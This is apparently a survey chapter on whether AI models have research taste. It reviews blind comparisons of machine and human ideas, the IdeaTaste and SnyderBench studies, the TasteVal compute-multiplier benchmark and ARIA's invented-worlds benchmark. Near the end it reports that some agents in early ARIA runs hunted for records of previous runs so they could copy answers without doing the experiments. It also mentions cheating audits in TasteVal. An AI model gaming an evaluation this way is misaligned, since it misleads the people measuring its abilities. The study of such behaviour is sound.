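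The Association for Human Mathematics complained about that release, saying mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, disagreed and compared the complaint to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 sets of results could do many new things with them. In a sense, mathematicians had also asked for the work, since they had posed the problems and spent years telling each other how much the answers mattered.

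### Scientists and companies on their own work

Few sciences have such a long list of precisely stated problems, so whoever runs an AI system has to find the questions. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote on Anthropic's website that work with Claude produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. The results were often correct but unremarkable, and human experts supplied the taste. At this rate, finding questions with interesting answers is likely to be harder than answering them.

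In another account, Schwartz says that he and Claude finished a physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Claude went through more than 110 drafts and was sloppy enough that Schwartz needed his own expertise to judge the work's accuracy. Experts thus contributed both by catching errors and by knowing what would interest their field. The need for experts to catch errors will probably shrink first as models improve, because it is easier to show that a result is wrong than that it is uninteresting.

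Schwartz's account of the 36 manuscripts is more informative than most success stories because it covers a large batch and Schwartz acknowledges that many of the results were dull. But most papers by people are unremarkable too, so the account doesn't show that Claude's ideas were worse than a typical researcher's. It also doesn't show how much Claude contributed and how much the experts did, since nobody ran the same projects without the experts.

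In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what they classified as led by Claude. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided that the rating models and their instructions stayed the same.

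Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The remaining 12% cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of all research and development work rather than of code changes. The 88% could also include both changes that a person spent a minute redirecting and changes that a person half wrote.

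Even a perfectly accurate version of either measure would miss most of problem selection. Suppose a researcher spends a morning choosing a project and an agent then works on it for a week without help. The agent does nearly all the work and may need no steering on any code change, but the researcher's choice determines whether that work is worth doing.

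## Blind comparisons of machine ideas with human research

In a blind comparison, reviewers rate machine ideas and human research without knowing which is which. The human research gives them a standard for judging the machine's ideas. A scientist who works with an AI system lacks that standard, and can report that its ideas were useful but not whether a colleague would have had better ones. Blinding keeps the reviewers' opinions of AI out of the scores, as long as they can't guess the source.

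### Ratings of untested ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. All ideas had to be about new ways of prompting language models, which researchers can test without much hardware. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factuality or safety, and an AI agent then wrote an idea on the same topic from the same instructions and template.

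The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. It produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, but all except about 200 were near-duplicates. The same model then compared the remaining ideas in pairs, much as the co-scientist does in its tournament, and the top-ranked ones went to the reviewers. Chenglei Si himself picked the best ideas from the agent's output for another set. A language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small check, experts trying to tell human and machine proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

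The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and gave these average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas | Machine ideas ranked by the model | Machine ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine ideas' lead in novelty held up in all three statistical analyses. The model-ranked ideas led by only 0.17 points in the overall score, which could easily be chance.

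The last two columns are the most informative about taste. Both sets came from the same pool and shared 17 of their 49 ideas, yet the ideas Si chose scored about half a point higher overall. The agent had apparently generated better ideas than the ones it ranked highest. Si and colleagues also tested language models as judges of the ideas. The best model agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time, and the automated reviewer from the first version of The AI Scientist did so 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

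The human ideas were not a demanding standard. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also seem to have judged ideas mainly by how exciting and new they sounded, and to have paid little attention to whether they were practical. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

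### Ratings after experts had carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the machine ideas led to good research. They randomly assigned one idea, written by either an expert or a language model, to each of 43 expert researchers. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Ratings of the machine ideas fell more after execution than ratings of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

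Some of this fall was to be expected. High scores are usually partly luck, so ideas that start with higher scores tend to drop more when someone rates them again. This effect would normally shrink a lead without reversing it, although with only 43 projects, chance could have reversed a small lead. Differences in skill among the researchers are a less likely explanation because the assignment was random.

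The finished projects gave reviewers information that the proposals lacked, most importantly whether the method worked. Experts who read only the proposals had favoured ideas that turned out no better than the alternatives, and often worse. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in human judgement as well as in the machine's ideas. High ratings for untested ideas, such as those research leaders gave in the SciMuse project, also warrant caution.

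The experiment tested ideas from a 2024 model and relied on people for experimental taste. It took more than 4,300 hours of expert work, so it is hard to repeat for each new model. Si's group has since automated the work of carrying out ideas and trained models on the results.

### Comparing proposals with a field's next papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas of computer science between January and August 2026. The study covered four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. To write the proposals, the agents searched a frozen collection of literature from these areas up to the end of 2025.

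Each agent wrote one proposal in at most 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues varied the information agents received about their area. One group received only a definition of the area, a second also received a topic, a third saw a list of the most common tasks and methods, and a fourth received a topic and could read earlier agents' proposals. The main comparison used 300 proposals for each combination of model, area and set-up.

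#### How the researchers measured a match

For citations, they measured the overlap between the sources of a proposal $a$ and those of a paper $h$:

$$J(a,h)=\frac{|C(a)\cap C(h)|}{|C(a)\cup C(h)|},$$

where $C$ is the set of earlier works that a document cites. If a proposal cites 10 works, a paper cites 20, and they share 5, the overlap is 5/25, or 0.2. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, averaged the overlaps in each direction, and combined the two averages so that the result is high only if both are. Otherwise 300 proposals on one popular topic could score well while ignoring the rest of the field.

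For ideas, a language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decided, heading by heading, whether any of them agreed. Rare agreements count for more. If a share $p_i$ of the 2026 papers agree with another 2026 paper on heading $i$, that heading has the weight

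$$w_i=-\log_2 p_i.$$

In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4.0% share an approach. A shared approach is rarer, so it counts about two and a half times as much as a shared problem. When three people judged 40 pairs of summaries, the model's decisions matched the majority's 70% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the heading.

As a human baseline, the researchers scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way. The agents reached about 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. The baseline on ideas is itself low, since the papers covered on average 12.3% of one another's ideas by this measure. The agents covered about 2.2%.

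The human researchers had some advantages, since they could read other work from 2026 and some of their papers continued a group's earlier project. There were also far more papers than proposals, which makes a match easier to find, but this difference in number explains little of the gap. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets of proposals to the same size as the set of papers, matching rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level. The models also gained no advantage from training data that might have included the 2026 papers. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones reached 14%.

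#### Problems and approaches

The agents' proposals matched the 2026 papers on problems much more often than on approaches. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a paper by Zhu and colleagues on language models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. On a computer with too little memory, fetching inactive experts from storage takes a lot of time. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to favour experts it had used recently. One agent identified the same problem, but its approach didn't match the paper's. It proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which experts it would use and fetching them early, which is a sensible engineering idea.

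Averaged over the four areas and, for the two models, over the four set-ups, the percentage of 2026 papers with a match under each heading was:

| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3 | 35.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Much of the difference between problems and approaches also appears among papers by people, which share problems about five times as often as approaches because an approach is more specific. As a share of the human level, Llama 4 Scout did about as well on approaches (31%) as on problems (26%), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches (5%) than on problems (8%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash also hardly ever matched a research plan.

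Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents are held back more by deciding how to pursue a problem than by knowing what to work on. This is only partly convincing, because the agents came close to the community's range of topics only when the researchers gave them topics. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents without a topic worked on 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the 2026 papers. The ten most common kinds made up 94% of the task labels on their proposals and 44% of those on the papers. With topics and access to earlier proposals, the agents worked on 192 kinds of task. On this evidence, the agents were also weak at problem selection, at least as a group, and being given topics hid much of that weakness.

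### Whether matching rewards conformity

A proposal that matches no paper from 2026 may be poor, or it may be a good idea that the field overlooked. Khosrowi argued that overlooked projects could be the most useful recommendations, but a matching score gives them no credit. Zhong and colleagues accept that publication shows what researchers chose to do, not what was worth doing. They therefore asked 11 experienced reviewers to blindly rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, with two reviews per document.

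The table below compares these ratings with idea matching. The matching figures are averages over the four areas for agents that had a topic and could read earlier proposals. The ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100 and cover 16 proposals per model, written in the other three set-ups.

| | Idea matching (%) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2 | 22.5 |
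| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3 | 46.9 |

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the worst ratings. Across the rest of the table, ratings also mostly rise as matching falls. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but choosing among these by matching would have selected the worst-rated one. This may be because vague proposals match more easily, since the model that judged the matches was told to ignore differences in detail.

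The comparison of individual proposals suggests the opposite. The reviewers put each document's chance of success in one of five bands. Converted to rough percentages, their ratings averaged 43% for proposals that matched a 2026 paper and 37% for those that didn't. Among papers by people, the unmatched ones averaged slightly higher, at about 58% against 55% for matched ones. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

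That inference is reasonable for the average proposal, but the difference is small and hardly appears in the overall ratings, which averaged 39.2 for matched proposals and 37.9 for unmatched ones. Overlooked opportunities are presumably rare, so the 48 unmatched proposals could include a few excellent ones despite their average. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the work of Si and colleagues shows that results can be far from expectations.

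The comparison between proposals and papers has two further problems. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which a proposal cannot do. The review was also only partly blind, because reviewers labelled the proposals as machine-written in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%. Both problems may have widened the gap in expected success (about 57% for papers and 40% for proposals). They matter less in comparisons between proposals.

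Matching is therefore a fair measure of how well a model anticipates a research community's work, but a poor measure of the quality of its ideas. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's and Google's entries came from their cheaper ranges, and OpenAI's only model in the study was the judge. A stronger model might not match more papers, since the better-rated models here matched fewer, but its proposals could well get higher ratings, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash already scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

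### Designs and questions in political science

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested much stronger models and asked separately about the study design and the question. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who supervised Hall's doctorate. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. This produced more than 260 usable proposals.

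Language models and doctoral candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody yet knew the answers, which study would teach them more about something important in American politics.

On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers 9% of the time, and almost every model from before 2026 lost more often than it won. From January 2026, almost all new models won more often than they lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates similar groups, such as districts where a party barely won an election and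 districts where it barely lost.

The models lost mostly on the value of the research question, even when their designs were excellent. This fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the best model can outdo experts at choosing experiments once someone has set the problem.

The comparison gave the models an advantage on designs and Snyder an advantage on questions. Snyder had to find data for his designs and make them work, while a model could propose a design without checking that the records exist. Some of his papers are also decades old, so the models' wins partly reflect how political scientists have since raised the standards for this kind of study. On questions, the models' ordinary attempts competed with highly cited papers from a long career, so a model that lost might still choose better questions than most political scientists. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, the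 human writers submitted ideas that were roughly average by their own standards.

Hall and Myers also report that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about the quality of the questions. The models could still lose under these conditions, because graders can share a general preference without agreeing on particular cases. Suppose every grader prefers Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but which pairs those are varies randomly between graders. Snyder would clearly win overall, and two graders would agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of pairs, exactly the rate expected from their shared preference alone. Such verdicts could show that Snyder's questions are better on average, but they would give a model almost no guidance about which of its own questions to keep.

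Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it, in which case no machine could compete. This may be true of science in general, but it is a weak explanation of their result, because the graders didn't know who had asked each question and would have had to guess from the text.

### Whether a contested target can be learned

Low agreement among experts can mean that they are bad at seeing which idea is better, or that neither idea is better by any standard they share. In the first case, a model could still learn from their judgements. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

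$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

When Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals, the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 62% of the time, a majority of five about 72%, and a majority of eleven about 80%. A model trained on enough such judgements could in principle outperform any of the researchers, because their errors would tend to cancel out. However, 53% is so close to the 50% expected by chance that there may have been nothing to learn from these first judgements.

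Measuring a model's taste is difficult even if there is a right answer. A model that always picked the better proposal would agree with a single expert only 62% of the time, so its score would be only slightly better than guessing. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology concluded that tests need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of human opinion reliably, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They studied judgements of toxic or unsafe text, not research ideas, but the difficulty is similar. Si and colleagues had two to four reviewers per idea, and Zhong and colleagues had two. That is enough to compare large groups of ideas, but not to tell with confidence which of two ideas is better.

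With the discussions and the confidence filter, Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68%. When they also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, agreement reached 83%, but the number of pairs written for the same prompt fell from 58 to 18. The remaining pairs are the easy ones, so they can test whether a model recognises a clearly bad proposal. Research leaders mostly need help with the close decisions, which the filtering removes.

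Even on the final, filtered set of 92 pairs, most models did no better than chance. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and reached 69% on pairs written for different prompts, according to Baig and colleagues' summary. It did worse when both proposals answered the same prompt, partly because it gave too much weight to how well they answered it. This suggests some of the models' disagreement with the experts comes from a correctable bias.

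The recorded discussions also show why the experts disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, and more careful reviewing could remove most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments can settle many such disputes, so a model trained on experimental results could become better at judging them than the experts whose opinions it started from.

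A further 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and ease of execution differently, and the rest had various other causes. No experiment can show how much importance should count against ease. A model could learn the average researcher's weights, or those of one laboratory, but someone would have to decide whose to use. Disagreements over weights probably matter more for problem selection than for experimental taste, because people who share a problem already agree on much of what they want to find out.

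## Experiments that measure how well models choose experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research released the TasteVal benchmark in October 2026. It compares how much compute a model and an expert need to make the same progress on a given problem. Using results as the standard avoids disagreements between experts.

### Separating choice from coding

A model could do well on such a test just by writing better code, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder writes the programs, runs them and reports what happened. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it wasn't told whether a model or a person was giving the instructions.

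Two more language models kept the roles separate. One read every description before the Coder saw it and rejected any that specified the code or left research decisions open. The other sent back any report in which the Coder interpreted the results or suggested what to try next.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts new text, with each language counting equally. The raw text includes 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so an equal share for every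 language would require repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition does harm, how strictly to filter out menus and spam, and which of these questions to test first.

A run ended after it had used one graphics processor (GPU) for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total. The Researcher's thinking time did not count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher could see its score on one dataset, but its final result came from a second dataset that it never saw.

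The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same Coder and budget as the models, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 models ran each task six times, and its result is the average. The comparison is demanding because a model's typical run is compared with the best of about three experts.

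### The compute multiplier

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s^*$. If $C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)$ and $C_{\text{model}}(s^*)$ are the GPU hours that each needed to get there, the compute multiplier is

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}.$$

The run with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finishes with after 40, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score the expert reached in 4, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

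Jaffe and Sherburn combined the tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average out to 1. A very weak model may never reach the score of the expert's first attempt, and the formula then doesn't separate it from an even weaker one. To measure models far from the human level, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, and used models that overlapped with both to convert the results into human units. The figure for the best model is thus partly an indirect estimate.

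### Results

The table shows some of the results. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. It does not depend on how quickly a model reached its result.

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
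| Best expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above the expert level. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its result hardly changes when all scores are based on the other seven. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

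The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The later figure held up well under changes to the method, such as comparing every model directly with the experts. Final scores show no such acceleration. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8).

Opus 5.5 also cost much less, at $282 per run on average, including the Coder and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The models might do even better if they could spend as much as the experts cost.

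### How efficiency can accelerate when scores do not

The two trends are compatible because progress on a research problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends its 40 hours at 0.8 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A better model that ends at 0.9 has a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5. Its score is only an eighth higher, but its multiplier is twice as high, because the expert needed 10 more hours to get from 0.8 to 0.9.

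From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about 1.6-fold for each extra 0.1 in the final score. If that held at every level, doubling a model's score from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise its multiplier about threefold, and doubling the score from 0.5 to 1 would raise the multiplier about tenfold. Efficiency would then appear to accelerate even if scores grew steadily.

The break in December 2025 is therefore weak evidence that models began to learn experimental taste faster. Part of it may reflect how hard the last improvements are for experts. However, the growth in final scores is too uncertain to rule out a moderate acceleration. Forecasters still have good reason to use the multiplier, since their models estimate how much computing better judgement can replace. The final score matters more to a laboratory that wants the best possible result, however long it takes, and on that score Opus 5.5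 leads the experts by only 14%.

### How the models and the experts worked

The best experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment. The hospital staff in the earlier example took the same precaution. The experts later ignored any gain smaller than this variation unless they had seen it more than once. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training).

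A researcher who doesn't measure how much results vary between identical runs can mistake noise for improvement. Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the researcher tries 20 useless changes once each. The best of them will appear to help by about 0.02, and the researcher may build the rest of the project on it. This mistake probably matters less in TasteVal than in most research, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little noise in the scoring. The models' habit of skipping this measurement would do more harm in a biology laboratory, where the same cells can respond differently from one week to the next.

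The experts also made smaller changes, usually one per experiment. They proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled one or two. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway unless something had broken. Bundling runs makes it harder to stop early when the first results are bad, but it evidently didn't prevent the best models from using their hours well.

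Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth GPU hour in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 typically got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings, much like the agents in Karpathy's autoresearch.

#### More time to think

Opus 5.0 chose better experiments when it reasoned for longer. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep reasoning while an experiment ran, requiring at least 200,000 tokens before the next experiment unless the current one finished first. This raised the multiplier by a further factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

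With the extra time, Opus 5.0 read more of the literature, often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. Zhang and colleagues had to build an experiment card to get similar behavior from their system. Since the weights were the same at every setting, TasteVal partly measures how much reasoning the model does.

#### One agent instead of two

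Researchers normally see their own code and logs, so the split into Researcher and Coder might have held the models back. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often.

### Foresight and feedback

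A researcher can save compute by predicting an experiment's result and skipping the experiment if the answer is clear, or by running it and making good use of the result. The multiplier doesn't show which of these saved the compute, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately.

They took 1,173 experiments from the runs on four tasks. A model saw the task, the earlier experiments with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and had to predict its score. The error on each experiment was

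$$\frac{|\text{predicted score}-\text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores in the run}},$$

with a maximum of 2. If scores in a run had moved by 0.02 from one experiment to the next and the prediction was wrong by 0.01, the error was 0.5.

Always predicting that the next score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Chance variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, but the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. If that trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

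This is much slower than the growth of the multiplier, so better predictions of exact scores are probably not the main reason models need less computing. They may instead have become better at learning from each result or at thinking of good experiments. However, a researcher choosing between two experiments needs to know only which is more promising, and a small improvement in that judgement could save many hours. The models in this test had no special training in prediction, but other researchers have tried such training with some success.

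#### Hiding the score

Most research has no score that reliably measures progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher was given the general goal but had no access to the scoring program, the validation data or its own scores. The efficiency multiplier fell by more than half for both models tested, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant.

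The figures probably understate how well the models compare with people under these conditions, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Nobody knows how much less efficient an expert would be without seeing scores.

Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. AlphaEvolve's users had to decide what their evaluator should measure, whereas here the models made part of that decision. The models still knew which problem to solve, and Jaffe and Sherburn had taken care to describe the goal clearly enough that success didn't depend on luck.

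### No inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn also wanted to know whether the solutions contained new ideas. Fable 5.0 searched the literature and sorted 540 final solutions by 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned solutions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed solutions combine published components in a way that nobody had published.
- Modified solutions change the structure of at least one component.
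- Invented solutions contain at least one component that is not in the literature.

None of the 540 was an invention. Fable also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions. More efficient runs contained more composed and modified solutions. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The human standard on these tasks therefore came from combining known methods well, and a model could beat it without a new idea. But the comparison can't show that models invent as often as people do. The models' zero out of 540 suggests a true rate below 1%, while the experts' zero out of about two dozen is compatible with a rate of one in ten. Forty GPU hours may also be too little time for an invention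 to improve results.

### Whether this is taste or metric optimisation

One could object that TasteVal measures how well a model can raise a score, not its taste. People chose the eight problems, defined the scores and made sure that improvement was possible. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can notice that a problem matters or that the usual measure of success is misleading, which is how a scientist shows taste.

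Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this, since they claim to measure only experimental taste. They also say that progress so far has come from shallow or moderate optimisation, meaning better settings and fairly difficult adaptations of known methods. The objection is fair against treating the multiplier as a measure of research taste in general, but it doesn't refute their narrower claim about experimental taste.

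The narrower claim also holds when the results are compared with ordinary search. FunSearch could test about a million programs, but Opus 5.5 had only about 24 experiments per run, so it had to leave nearly all its options untested. Choosing what to test better than an expert does takes judgement, even when the goal is a numerical score. Cheating is unlikely to explain the results, because a model audited every run, the researchers confirmed what it flagged, and the audit found no violations in the newest models' final solutions.

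Models do worse when they have no numerical score to improve. Baig and colleagues found this for research proposals, and Hall and Myers found it for research questions in political science.

#### What the tasks leave out

TasteVal may make models look better than they would in a real laboratory because its tasks are unusually convenient. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, the experiments fit on one GPU, and no task requires the Researcher to coordinate with colleagues. AI companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs, and a single experiment at that scale can use up much of a budget.

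TasteVal also runs experiments one at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same machine, not in the same time on half as many machines. A large cluster lets researchers run many experiments at once, but leaves them fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. TasteVal does not measure how well models plan such a batch.

These limits matter because the results have already changed some forecasts. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks that AI able to build its own successors is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He based this partly on TasteVal and partly on AI's recent results in mathematics, which he found creative. In the AI Futures model, Jaffe and Sherburn's trend also raised from 51% to 88% the chance that improvements in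 taste alone would make AI progress speed up without more hardware. Like the earlier date for superintelligence, this figure depends on their assumption about problem selection, about which TasteVal provides no evidence.

#### Where the improvement came from

TasteVal compares finished products that differ in size, training data and much else, so it can't show which kind of training improved their choice of experiments. The multiplier rises with a general index of AI capability, which suggests that much of the gain comes with greater overall ability. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, and that the gains may be a by-product of general training. If so, progress could speed up once companies train for it directly. That would clearly show that models can acquire experimental taste, but not whether they can acquire it from the outcomes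 of research.

### Discovering the rules of invented worlds

Besides optimising a score, scientists use experiments to find out how something works, and they must decide for themselves when they have understood it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, tested models on this for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world follows about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model can't answer from memory.

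The Albert system explores a world with three to six simulated instruments. After a first look around, a Theorist agent proposes several hypotheses, some safe and some risky, with an experiment for each. A Director agent chooses which to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the Director decides it has found all the rules or 24 hours pass.

Success varied a lot between worlds. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models did better overall, and most of the improvement came within about six months.

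These scores are somewhat generous because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false rules. A model that found three rules and made up two others scored the same as one that found three and reported that it couldn't find the rest, although a scientist would trust the second much more. The published scores also don't separate the Director's choices from the Theorist's ideas. If Albert missed a rule, the Theorist may never have proposed it, or the Director may have passed it over.

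Another weakness of early versions was that some agents looked for the records of previous runs and tried to use them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from one another. Reading earlier results is normal in science, but here it would have let agents look up the answer without having to discover it.

#### A budget for experiments

In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, and each further one lowered the score. The measurements were noisy, but the final score used the alloy's true quality, so trusting one lucky measurement would hurt an agent's score.

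Some agents could also write their own programs to guide the search. With this ability, Gemini 3.1 made the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments per run, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's programs were often ambitious optimisers that ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 more often kept the best alloy so far and tried small variations on it. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, its average fell to about 22 or 23 experiments.

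Rowstron and Chadha found that adding programs and memory brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. The two models, Gemini and GPT-5.4, differed mostly in their judgement of how large a search the budget allowed. A chemist who has to make each alloy by hand would prefer GPT-5.4's approach, though one with a fast robot might reasonably prefer Gemini's.

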